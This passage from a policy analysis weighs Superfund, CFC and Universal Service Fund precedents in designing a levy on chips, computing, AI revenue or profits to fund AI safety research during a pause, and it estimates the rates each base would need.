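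It seems more likely that the government overestimated how much taxable chemical trade there was than that the shortfall came mainly from importers being slow to understand the rules. If importers had been the main problem, receipts should have jumped in the second year, but they rose by only 18 percent. The forecast changed much more, falling from $1.69 billion to $1.15 billion and then to $697 million. The industry's own projection also supports this explanation. The American Chemistry Council's *Superfund Excise Taxes Disadvantage U.S. Manufacturers* puts the cost of the chemical taxes from 2027 to 2031 at $3 billion, or $600 million a year, while early estimates from the Congressional Budget Office implied about $1.5 billion a year.

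The estimate for the year to September 2025, published in that year's budget documents, was much more accurate than earlier ones, coming within 1 percent of the $1.607 billion collected. The Treasury expects $1.71 billion for the year to September 2026. Receipts still vary by quarter, from $339 million to $484 million in OpenOMB's *Hazardous Substance Superfund*, so a laboratory funded directly from such a tax would need some savings to get through a weak quarter.

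The chemical forecast is the most worrying precedent for an AI levy. A levy on something officials already count would probably raise close to its estimate. A levy on "AI services" would run into the importers' problem, because somebody would have to judge how much AI a product contains to decide whether it counts. Based on the chemical taxes, a government that needs $1 billion in the first year should perhaps set the rate as if the base were a third of its estimate, then cut the rate if it raises too much.

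Superfund also shows that a new tax can displace existing funding. Congress originally meant the taxes to add to the program's regular budget. In 2024 it cut that budget by $744.5 million, and the tax money partly made up the difference, according to the EPA. By 2026 the program's long-term cleanup work no longer received any regular appropriation. Something similar could easily happen to AI safety research. A $1 billion levy would roughly double the money available outside the companies only if foundations kept giving, and donors with other causes might reasonably conclude that the government was already funding this one. A law could require matching from public budgets, but it couldn't require foundations to continue their grants.

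Sometimes a program has trouble spending the money a levy raises. Susan Bodine, who ran the EPA's waste office under President George W. Bush, told Bogardus and Borst that the program was holding more than it spent, with an uncommitted balance of about $5.5 billion in 2024. Cleanup sites and research groups both take years to plan, which is a reason to let a safety fund carry money over from one year to the next.

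Ten Republican senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *Pay Less at the Pump Act of 2026* (2026), which would end the petroleum tax, and Ripon Advance's *Superfund Tax would be eliminated under Carey's newly proposed bill* reports a House version that its sponsor says would save taxpayers $10.5 billion over ten years. The American Chemistry Council wants the chemical taxes repealed, saying that five of the 42 chemicals, such as ethylene and benzene, account for most of the tax and that its members have already paid to clean up their own sites. A base that narrow gives a small number of companies a strong reason to lobby. An AI levy would have much the same problem, since a few large companies would pay most of it whichever base a government chose.

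Taxing several bases would protect funding only if they shrink at different times. Chip sales, data-center computing, AI revenue and AI profits all depend on spending by the same industry, so they are more alike than oil and general corporate income were. Still, a chip halt would reduce chip sales much more than the other three. Each tax would also need its own definitions and forms and create its own ways to cheat, and Superfund had trouble with just one new definition.

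### Ozone-depleting chemicals: taxing something on its way out

Unlike the oil and phone levies, the tax that Congress put on ozone-depleting chemicals had a base that the government was deliberately eliminating. In the 1980s scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut production in stages. The United States stopped most production and imports of new halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, at the end of 1993 and did the same for new CFCs two years later.

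The tax on ozone-depleting chemicals began on January 1, 1990. It was a base rate of $1.37 per pound multiplied by the chemical's ozone-depletion factor, which measures how much damage a pound does compared with a pound of CFC-11, a common refrigerant and foaming agent. The tax on a pound of CFC-11 or CFC-12 was therefore $1.37, more than the chemical itself had cost. The tax on a pound of CFC-113, a solvent with a factor of 0.8, was about $1.10. The most damaging halon had a factor of 10, but Congress taxed halons at a much lower rate for the first few years.

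Congress then raised the rate quickly, to $1.67 in 1992, $3.35 in 1993, $4.35 in 1994 and $5.35 in 1995. It has gone up by 45 cents every year since, reaching $19.30 in 2026, but the market it applies to has almost disappeared.

Raising the rate can keep revenue steady for a while as the base shrinks. At the 1990 rate of $1.37 a pound, sales of 100 million pounds bring in $137 million. At the 1995 rate of $5.35, about 26 million pounds bring in the same amount, so sales could fall by nearly three quarters over those years without reducing revenue. Receipts seem to have reached several hundred million dollars a year in the first half of the 1990s before falling to a small fraction of that by the end of the decade.

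No tax rate could have prevented the fall in revenue, because the production ban left hardly any CFCs to tax. The tax remained a useful source of money during the phase-out but not after it. A higher rate can make up for a shrinking tax base, but not for one that has disappeared. Frontier training under a broad pause would be like CFCs after 1995, as would new chips during a chip halt.

The phase-out also helps explain who could afford to pay. Limits on production pushed up the chemicals' price, which would have given the remaining producers a windfall, and the tax took part of it. A chip halt could produce a similar windfall for companies that already own chips, if customers still want the computing.

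Unlike most excise taxes, this one also applied to existing stocks. When it took effect, wholesalers and manufacturers owed tax on the chemicals already in their warehouses, and each time the rate rose they owed the difference on whatever they still held. When the rate for CFC-12 rose from $1.67 to $3.35 a pound on January 1, 1993, a company holding 10,000 pounds owed another $1.68 a pound, or $16,800. Small stocks were exempt. Congress wanted to stop companies from buying ahead of each increase, and taxing stocks removed most of the reason to do so, because a pound bought in December was ultimately taxed as much as one bought in January.

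For AI, the equivalent would be a charge on chips that data centers already own. Suppose a government charged $100 for each H100-equivalent on the first day of a levy, and raised the charge by $50 a year. A company holding 100,000 H100-equivalents would owe $10 million at the start and another $5 million each year it kept them. This part of the levy would raise money even if sales of new chips stopped. It would also discourage companies from rushing to buy chips before the levy began.

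Existing stock is hard to tax because officials have to find it. For refrigerants, they relied on companies to report their own stock, and a small dealer could understate it without much risk. Chips in a few very large data centers would be easier to count than drums of refrigerant, but smaller holdings would be harder. A charge on installed chips would also raise less each year during a long chip halt as machines failed or owners retired them, and raising the charge would speed up the retirements. Owners may feel cheated, since they bought the chips under different rules, and some of them would be universities or hospitals that have nothing to do with frontier training.

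High tax rates on a scarce product also attracted smugglers. In 1995 the federal tax on a standard 30-pound cylinder of CFC-12 was about $160, and car owners needed the chemical for older air conditioners. Developing countries could legally keep making CFCs until 2010, so cheap supplies were available abroad. Some smugglers labeled their shipments as recycled material, which the import limits didn't cover. Others declared them as cargo bound for another country but kept them in the United States. By the mid-1990s, customs officers in Miami reportedly ranked CFCs second only to illegal drugs in smuggled value.

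The tax wasn't the only cause of refrigerant smuggling, because the ban made legal supplies scarce after 1995, and the two effects are hard to separate. But smuggled cylinders avoided the tax as well as the ban, so the tax was losing revenue to smuggling just as legal sales were disappearing. Advanced chips are worth far more per pound than refrigerant, and smugglers already move them around export controls. Anything that raises the legal price of chips, including a tax, would make smuggling them more profitable.

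Congress did anticipate one simpler form of avoidance, making a product abroad with CFCs and then importing it. It taxed imported goods that contained the chemicals or were made with them, such as refrigerators and some electronics, according to the amount of chemical involved. An importer who couldn't supply that figure could often pay 1 percent of the product's value instead. For imported chemicals, Superfund charges 10 percent of the value if the importer doesn't provide the information in time. A levy on chips would need a similar rule for imported servers that contain them.

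### Phone bills: a rate that adjusts itself

The Universal Service Fund subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, low-income households, schools, libraries and rural health clinics. It costs about $8 billion a year. Phone companies pay for it through a percentage charge on their revenue from interstate and international calls, which they usually pass on to customers in their bills. The Federal Communications Commission runs the fund through a nonprofit, the Universal Service Administrative Company.

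The FCC, not Congress, sets the rate every three months by dividing the programs' expected cost by the phone revenue that companies expect to collect. When revenue falls, the rate rises enough to make up for it.

Companies recover the charge from customers, so it becomes part of their revenue, and the FCC subtracts it before working out the rate. The FCC also takes off 1 percent for bills that will go unpaid. tlp.law's *FCC Announces Proposed USF Q3 Contribution Factor* (2026) gives total revenue of $7.222 billion for July to September 2026 and an adjusted base of $5.167 billion, which implies that the programs needed about $2.003 billion. Subtracting that from total revenue leaves $5.219 billion, and taking off 1 percent gives the adjusted base. Dividing $2.003 billion by the adjusted base gives a rate of 38.8 percent, rounded up.

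The same method gives the figures for the rest of 2026. tlp.law's *FCC Announces Proposed USF Q1 Contribution Factor* (2025) gives first-quarter revenue, and USAC's *Quarterly Contribution Base for the Fourth Quarter 2026* (2026) gives fourth-quarter revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Universal Service Fund Contribution Factor to Hit 37% in Q2* (2026) gives the amount needed for the second quarter. Second-quarter revenue and the amounts needed for the other quarters are calculated from the formula.

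| Quarter of 2026 | Phone revenue | Amount needed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $7.60 billion | $2.06 billion | 37.6% |
| April to June | about $7.5 billion | $2.02 billion | 37.0% |
| July to September | $7.22 billion | $2.00 billion | 38.8% |
| October to December | $6.91 billion | $2.03 billion | 42.0% |

Phone revenue fell by 9 percent between the first quarter and the last, but the fund's income fell by only about 1.5 percent, which is impressively steady. The programs cost roughly the same in each quarter, so almost all of the rate's increase from 37.6 to 42.0 percent came from the shrinking base. The rate set a record in the summer even though the FCC had just cut its estimate of the programs' needs by $125 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *USF Contribution Factor Hits Record 38.8% in Third Quarter* (2026). The next quarter's rate, announced in USAC's *Announcements*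 (2026), broke that record by more than three percentage points. A year earlier, the rate was 38.1 percent (FCC, 2025).

According to a Broadband Breakfast story reposted on longform.social, chargeable revenue has fallen by more than 47 percent since late 2015. The base is shrinking partly because people have moved to messaging and video calls over internet connections, and the fund doesn't charge for those connections.

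A high rate gives customers another reason to leave. The main danger of an automatic rate is that their leaving pushes the rate up, which drives away more customers, and the rate may never settle. In the earlier example of 100 units and one lost sale for each dollar of tax, no tax could raise more than $2,500. A formula set to raise $2,400 settles at a tax of $40, but one set to raise $3,000 keeps increasing the tax until nobody buys anything. Phone service hasn't reached that point, since the fund is still getting its money. But if phone revenue before the charge halved again and the programs cost the same, the rate would have to be about 84 percent.

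An AI levy would start from a much better position because its rate could be so low. Raising $1 billion a year from a $100 billion base would take a 1 percent rate. If the base then halved, the rate would rise to 2 percent, and customers would hardly notice. With a $10 billion base, halving would raise the rate from 10 to 20 percent, and the phone fund's problem would start to matter.

An automatic rate also in effect makes taxpayers cover whatever the programs cost, so the people who spend the money have little reason to economize and the companies paying can't predict next year's bill. Opponents argued that letting an agency set the charge was unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court upheld the system in 2025, as JSI's *FCC Sets Fourth Quarter 2025 USF Contribution Factor at 38.1%* (2025) notes. Congress could avoid much of this argument over an AI levy by fixing the amount to raise, say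 $1 billion a year adjusted for inflation, and having the agency only calculate the rate.

The phone fund discourages companies from understating their projected revenue. Companies report projections every quarter and actual revenue once a year, and USAC then settles the difference. A company that projected too little pays on the missing revenue at the average of the year's two highest rates, while one that projected too much gets a refund at the average of the two lowest. At the 2026 rates, ignoring smaller adjustments, a company that left out $100 million would owe $40.4 million later, and one that overstated by $100 million would get back $37.3 million. The settlement wouldn't catch a company that also lied in its annual report, so auditors would have to do that.

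Most reform proposals would broaden the fund's base. Trade groups have suggested charging broadband providers or large technology companies. The broadband providers favor charging the technology companies, as does FCC chairman Brendan Carr. Each group wants a broader base that excludes its own members. Lawmakers have worked on this for years without agreeing, perhaps partly because the formula has kept the money flowing and they haven't been forced to act.

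A cap would limit how far the rate could rise as the base shrank, and a reserve could cover the lost revenue. Suppose an AI levy had to raise $1 billion a year, with a maximum rate of 2 percent. If the base fell from $100 billion to $40 billion, raising the full amount would require a rate of 2.5 percent. At the 2 percent cap, the levy would raise $800 million, and a $4.5 billion reserve could cover the $200 million annual shortfall for more than 20 years. If the base fell to nothing, the reserve would last about four and a half years.

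## How much could each base raise before and during a pause?

In late 2026 the AI industry's chip sales, computing, revenue and exceptional profits are each worth more than $100 billion a year, so a rate of 1 percent or less on any of them would meet the lower target. A pause would shrink them by very different amounts, but there is little evidence on how much, so any estimate of the rates needed has to be a range based on stated assumptions.

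### The four bases today

NVIDIA sold $107.6 billion of data-center products in the three months to October 25, 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. At that pace, it would sell about $430 billion a year. That figure includes some networking equipment but leaves out every other chip maker. The research group Epoch AI covers four other large ones, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, in its *AI Chip Sales* database. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s between July and September, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. There seems to be no dollar total for all chip makers, but a levy on all of them would probably have a base larger than $430 billion.

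The chip base is also still growing. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the current quarter, although that quarter has an extra week (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). The forecast assumes no sales of data-center computing chips to China.

The latest worldwide estimate of AI computing capacity is about a year old. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, out of around 20 million sold by then. That assumes chips start running three months after they are sold. If the delay is six months, the estimate falls to about 12 million. The stock has grown a lot since. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would mean roughly 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026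 if growth held up.

If 16 million H100-equivalents ran for all 8,760 hours of a year, they would supply about 140 billion chip-hours, and a charge of 1 cent per chip-hour would raise about $1.4 billion. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that renting a comparable chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, so the charge would be only 0.3 to 0.7 percent of the rental price.

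Electricity use is a second way to measure the same activity. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centers used about 485 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025. A levy of about 2 cents per kilowatt-hour would raise $10 billion, and about a fifth of a cent would raise $1 billion. But most of that electricity probably doesn't go to AI. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the chips in the sales database would draw more than 10 gigawatts on their own. Cooling and other overheads roughly double this. Twenty gigawatts running all year comes to 175 billion kilowatt-hours, a little over a third of the total. A levy on AI's share alone would need to be nearly 6 cents per kilowatt-hour to raise $10 billion.

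AI revenue is still smaller than chip sales. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning a combined $105 billion a year by August, and cites an estimate from the research firm Exponential View that puts revenue from all generative AI at close to $200 billion. Both figures extrapolate from a recent period to a full year, which makes them less reliable than they look. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a private research firm, estimates that the company was earning $80 billion a year by the end of October, but the revenue Anthropic recorded from July to September comes to only $68 billion a year. When a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price and OpenAI records only its own share, so a tax law would have to choose one method.

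Most of the profits are Nvidia's. Its operating income for the quarter was $77.5 billion, or 67 percent of revenue, which is an annual rate of $310 billion. Only the profit above what investors would have required counts as exceptional. If an operating margin of 20 percent would have satisfied them, that is about $217 billion a year. The 20 percent is a guess, and at 30 percent the base falls to about $171 billion.

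These four figures can't be added together, because much of the same money is counted in each as it moves from customers and investors to chip makers. They are also worldwide totals, and a single country could probably tax only part of any of them.

### How much would a pause remove?

A narrow pause stops only the largest training runs, which account for a minority of developers' spending on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu estimated the share of that spending that went to final training runs, which produce the released models. It was 9.6 percent at OpenAI in 2024. At Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed the necessary figures in stock-market filings, it was 12.3 and 22.6 percent. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released.

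Three companies are a small sample, and the estimates have wide margins of error. MiniMax's figure is high mainly because of one video model whose cost Denain and Wu could only estimate roughly, and without that model's family the share falls to about 12 percent. Still, a company spending $5 billion on research computing and one spending $141 million both put most of it into something other than the final run.

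A broad pause stops the experiments too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together, these five leading developers used about 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the 16 million in operation. The DeepMind figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million, because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its chips among the lab, its cloud customers and its other products. Even so, Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing. Other likely users include smaller developers, companies running freely downloadable models, and systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

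Much of the five developers' computing already serves customers. OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and customers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing that year and $2.7 billion on serving customers, a research share of 60 percent. If research typically takes 50 to 60 percent of computing at all five, a broad pause would free about 19 to 23 percent of the world's AI computing, and a narrow pause only 2 to 5 percent.

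The broad figure could be too low. The share would be about 37 percent if only 12 million H100-equivalents were running and 73 percent of the developers' computing went to something other than serving paying customers, as Gan found in one company's 2026 accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been growing faster than the rest of the industry, so a ceiling of 40 percent seems reasonable.

Developers might rent out the freed chips. In 2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. So a developer's chips can move to a rival's customers within months, at least while demand is strong. A levy on computing could therefore lose between zero and 40 percent of its base. In a chip halt the upper figure should be lower, perhaps 20 percent, because customers who couldn't get new chips would want the freed ones.

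Chip sales are much more exposed to a pause. The world's stock of AI computing tripled during 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents sold, so buyers must have added about 13 million that year. A broad pause would have freed 3 to 4 million, enough to cut sales by about 25 percent even if nobody changed their plans. But nearly all of the 2025 purchases were for expansion. If companies stopped expanding and only replaced a fifth of the stock each year, they would buy 4 million, 70 percent less than in 2025. Most of the chips are less than two years old and wouldn't need replacing soon, so a fall of 80 percent is quite possible.

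Nvidia's exceptional profit would fall by a slightly larger percentage than its sales, because it spends $9.2 billion a quarter on research, salaries and other operating costs that it couldn't cut quickly. If data-center sales fell by 80 percent and nothing else changed, its operating income would drop from $77.5 billion a quarter to about $13 billion, and its exceptional profit would shrink by 87 percent.

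AI revenue could easily keep rising during a pause. You and Bye think it would "almost certainly continue to grow for a while" if models stopped improving tomorrow, because many people and firms haven't yet adopted existing models. But revenue could also fall, for example by 40 percent if prices halved and use rose by only a fifth.

### The rate each base would need

The formula for the required rate is:

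required rate = target / [base × (1 − share the pause removes) × (1 − share lost to avoidance)]

Nobody has measured avoidance of a tax that doesn't exist yet, so these estimates assume that firms avoid 10 to 30 percent of a levy on chips, computing or revenue, and 20 to 50 percent of one on profits, which multinational companies can move between countries more easily. Even 30 percent may be too low for a base that officials can't easily count, given how far Superfund's chemical taxes fell short of their forecasts. The best case for each pause leaves out growth because a research budget shouldn't depend on it.

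| Levy base | Size per year before a pause | Removed by a narrow pause | Removed by a broad pause | Removed by a pause with a chip halt | Lost to avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | $430 billion | 5–25% | 25–80% | 100% | 10–30% |
| Data-center computing | 140 billion chip-hours | 0–5% | 0–40% | 0–20% | 10–30% |
| AI revenue | $200 billion | 0–10% | 0–40% | 0–40% | 10–30% |
| Exceptional profits (Nvidia) | $217 billion | 5–27% | 27–87% | 100% | 20–50% |

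The computing figure uses the 16 million H100-equivalents of late 2025, the latest estimate of what was actually running. If the stock is now 40 million, every rate for computing would be 60 percent lower.

For example, suppose a broad pause under pessimistic assumptions removes 80 percent of $430 billion in chip sales, leaving $86 billion. If avoidance removes 30 percent of that, about $60 billion remains to be taxed, and raising $10 billion would require a rate of about 17 percent. The rest of the table is calculated the same way, with rates on computing given in cents per H100-equivalent hour.

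| Levy base | Yearly target | Before a pause | Narrow pause | Broad pause | Pause with a chip halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | $1 billion | 0.26–0.33% | 0.27–0.44% | 0.34–1.7% | No rate works |
| Chip sales | $10 billion | 2.6–3.3% | 2.7–4.4% | 3.4–17% | No rate works |
| Data-center computing | $1 billion | 0.8–1.0 cents | 0.8–1.1 cents | 0.8–1.7 cents | 0.8–1.3 cents |
| Data-center computing | $10 billion | 8–10 cents | 8–11 cents | 8–17 cents | 8–13 cents |
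| AI revenue | $1 billion | 0.56–0.71% | 0.56–0.79% | 0.56–1.2% | 0.56–1.2% |
| AI revenue | $10 billion | 5.6–7.1% | 5.6–7.9% | 5.6–12% | 5.6–12% |
| Exceptional profits (Nvidia) | $1 billion | 0.58–0.92% | 0.61–1.3% | 0.79–7.1% | No rate works |
| Exceptional profits (Nvidia) | $10 billion | 5.8–9.2% | 6.1–13% | 7.9–71% | No rate works |

Every base that survives the pause could easily meet the lower target. Even a levy of 1.7 cents an hour would add only about 1 percent to the price of renting a chip. The higher target is harder to meet. A levy of 17 cents an hour would add 6 to 11 percent to that price, and customers would notice a 12 percent tax on AI revenue.

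Chip sales are the cheapest base to tax today but one of the least reliable during a pause. Before a pause, a 1 percent levy would raise between $3 billion and $3.9 billion a year. At that rate, it would take about 14 to 18 months to build the $4.5 billion reserve needed to fund the lower target for five years. During a broad pause, the levy rate needed in the worst case is almost five times the rate needed in the best case, compared with about twice for computing and revenue.

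The formula also assumes that the levy doesn't shrink the base, which is fair at 1 percent but clearly wrong at 71 percent. The highest rates in the table therefore indicate that the base couldn't meet the target, not that a government could charge those rates.

### Could a pause make developers profitable?

The profit figures leave out the model developers because they have earned so little. A broad pause might change that, and the accounts Anthropic published before its stock-market listing in November 2026 suggest how. In the third quarter the company had an operating loss of $567 million, on revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The amended filing raised the adjusted margin, which excludes stock-based pay and some charitable charges, from 11 percent to 15 percent.

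Computing and infrastructure accounted for $9.9 billion of the expenses, according to Sacra's summary of the filing. The share spent on research isn't clear. If it was half, and Anthropic could stop paying for it without losing any customers, the company would have saved $4.9 billion and made an operating profit of $4.4 billion, or 26 percent of revenue. If it was three quarters, the profit would have been $6.8 billion, or 40 percent. Over a year, these profits would come to between $17 billion and $27 billion. Safety research would use some of the freed computing, but at about 6 percent of the research total, it would make little difference to these figures.

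Anthropic can't stop paying for all its computers at once, but it could stop paying for some of them fairly quickly. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that the company bought $5 billion of computing in the quarter under short-term agreements, which Anthropic says currently cost significantly more than its long contracts. If chips freed from research had taken over that work, the quarter's loss would have become a profit of about $4.4 billion, and Anthropic would not have had to break any long contracts.

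OpenAI could see a similar gain. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. If half of that is still for research, a pause would save it $25 billion a year. With Anthropic's $20 billion to $30 billion, the combined saving would be about $50 billion a year. This would matter most in a chip halt, when Nvidia would have no profits from new chips. After the same allowance for avoidance, a levy on the full $50 billion would need a rate of 2.5 to 4 percent to meet the lower target and 25 to 40 percent to meet the higher one. These rates are a best case, because some of the saving would only cancel existing losses, and some of the rest would be an ordinary return on the developers' investments.

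### What would push profits and revenue down

Long contracts are the biggest reason to doubt that developers would keep these savings. By the time of its amended filing, Anthropic's commitments had grown to about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. MarketWatch reports that $447.5 billion of this is due before the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the year ending September 2027. That year's payments are more than the $68 billion a year that the company was earning in the third quarter.

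Suppose a broad pause began now and Anthropic's revenue stayed at $68 billion. Its costs other than computing, excluding the one-off donation charges, are about $23 billion a year. Adding the $69.8 billion of commitments brings spending to about $92 billion, which leaves a shortfall of $24 billion. At Sacra's more recent revenue estimate of $80 billion, the shortfall would still be about $12 billion. This is only a rough guide, because payments due in a year aren't the same as expenses in the accounts, but on the $68 billion figure a profit of up to $27 billion would become a loss of similar size.

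Anthropic wouldn't go bankrupt quickly. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the first half of the year at positive $3.9 billion. It could also rent out computers it didn't need, as xAI has done. But in a broad pause every large developer would have spare capacity at the same time, and rents would probably fall. A chip halt would keep rents higher, since nobody could undercut existing data centers with newer machines. A levy on profits would then raise more from chip owners and less from developers who had already agreed to fixed prices.

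A pause would also put downward pressure on prices for AI services. Under most versions of a pause, companies behind the frontier could still train models up to the level of the best existing ones, so they would catch up with the leaders. *Data Insights* reports that the best freely downloadable models now trail the closed ones by only six or seven months on hacking skills.

Price competition could sharply reduce Anthropic's revenue. According to Sacra, a million output tokens cost $50 from Fable 5.1, one of its most capable models, and $10 from the cheaper Sonnet 5.5. If a rival offered Fable's quality at Sonnet's price and Anthropic had to match it, customers would need to buy five times as many tokens to keep that revenue level. Price cuts and discounts had already taken about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Epoch AI finds that, over a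 longer period, the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

Those price falls partly reflect research that a broad pause would stop, so prices might drop more slowly than before. Developers would still face competitors' past price cuts and have little protection if customers left. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Customers had contracted to pay $13.8 billion for services it hadn't yet delivered, about a fifth of what the company owes over the coming year.

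If token prices fell, a levy on revenue or profits would lose far more income than a fixed charge per chip-hour, which would keep raising money as long as the chips ran.

The pause would also reduce investment, which pays for most of the chips. AI companies and their suppliers are spending nearly $1 trillion a year, about five times what all generative AI earns from customers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash their businesses bring in during the third quarter of 2026. The largest developers are planning infrastructure that costs far more than their profits, and possibly more than they can raise themselves, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). This spending depends on investors expecting much larger sales later.

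A slowdown in growth has already worried those investors. *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026) argues that Anthropic's monthly revenue barely rose from July to September. It links this to the falling share prices of smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which borrowed tens of billions of dollars on the assumption that demand would keep growing fast. Sacra's October figure suggests the growth came back, so Blodget may have read too much into one quarter. But if one slow quarter can worry investors this much, a government order to stop frontier research would presumably worry them much more. Companies with large debts would then have to cut their chip orders first, because they can't cancel interest payments.

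Nvidia's supply commitments, the amounts it has agreed to pay for components and manufacturing, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer. The new total is more than a year of operating income at the current rate. In a mild slowdown Nvidia could spread the deliveries over a longer period, but in a chip halt it might have to pay for parts it couldn't sell. The losses could wipe out its taxable profit during the halt and, if the levy let companies set past losses against later profits, for some time afterwards.

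## Would a tax on advanced chips still raise money?

A tax on advanced chips would raise money during a pause only while companies kept buying them. The amount raised would also depend on details that look minor, such as where a chip is when the tax falls due and how the law describes it.

### When the tax would fall due

Most advanced chips change hands several times before anyone uses them. Nvidia designs a chip in California and pays TSMC to make it in Taiwan. Nvidia often sells the chip to a server maker, which ships the finished machines to a data center. Legal ownership, or title, passes wherever the contract says, which may well be Taiwan.

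A US manufacturer's excise tax generally falls due when title passes from the maker or importer to a buyer. A customs duty falls due when goods enter the country for use there, or when they leave a bonded warehouse, where importers can store goods before paying the duty. If Congress taxed only sales made inside the United States, Nvidia could arrange for title to pass in Taiwan and owe nothing. The tax would have to cover imports as well, with a credit so that nobody paid it twice on the same chip.

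Neither method covers a chip that goes straight from Taiwan to a data center in a third country. In November, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a deal (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026) to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars of advanced American chips, many of which will probably never enter the United States. Congress could still tax Nvidia on its worldwide sales, because Nvidia is an American company. A 1 percent levy would raise $200 million on every $20 billion of such sales.

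### The tariff that already exists

The United States already charges a 25 percent tariff on a few advanced chips. President Trump imposed it in January 2026 under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) covers only chips whose processing speed and memory speed fall inside two narrow bands. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are covered, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act*. The tariff exempts chips for large US data centers, research, startups, repairs, consumer products, industry and government.

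Those exemptions leave the duty falling mainly on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China. Washington lets Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, but the chips come to the United States first and are subject to the 25 percent duty. Importers can usually reclaim nearly all the duty on goods they re-export, through a refund called drawback, but the proclamation doesn't allow it for these chips.

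The tariff replaced a cruder arrangement. In August 2025 the administration said Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain sales to China. According to Representative Gregory Meeks's account in *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026), Nvidia's general counsel warned that paying the government directly had no legal basis, and officials then devised the tariff. The account is a secondhand report of Meeks's summary of a private interview, but it would explain why chips bound for China take a roundabout route.

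The government doesn't seem to have published how much the tariff has raised, but Nvidia's sales suggest an upper limit. In mid-July a Commerce official told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter ending October 25 (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). If the government collected 25 percent of the sale price on all of them, the tariff raised $600 million.

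Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume. Beijing had been restricting imports, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for approval. A research fund that depended on this duty could have received $600 million in one quarter and nothing in the next.

The United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 and collected almost none of the tariff on them (Hsiao, 2026, *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*). Hsiao attributes this to the exemption for data centers, but the tariff's narrow bands probably matter as much. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too fast for either band, so importers would owe nothing on them even without the exemption. A 1 percent levy on all those imports would have raised $1.4 billion in six months, more than the lower target for a full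 year.

The administration may widen the tariff. The Commerce Department's review of the data-center exemption was due on July 1 but still hadn't appeared in late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said that companies producing in the United States would not pay (The Korea Times, 2026, *Lutnick*). That exemption might encourage companies to build chip factories in the United States, but a research levy with the same exemption would lose its tax base as production moved there. A president can also change these tariffs by proclamation, and only Congress could reserve the money for safety research.

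### The ban on export taxes

The US Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State," and the Supreme Court has read this strictly. In 1998 it struck down, for exports, a harbor charge of 0.125 percent of cargo value. In 1923 it barred a tax on baseball equipment that a manufacturer had handed to a carrier for shipment to Venezuela. But in 1904 it upheld a tax on making a type of cheese, even though the maker had produced it for export.

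On these precedents, Congress could probably tax the manufacture of all advanced chips in the United States, but not their sale to foreign buyers. This limit matters little while most of the chips are made in Taiwan, because a chip shipped from Taiwan to Qatar is not exported from an American state. It would matter more as TSMC's Arizona factories grew, because a tax on sales would have to exempt the chips they exported.

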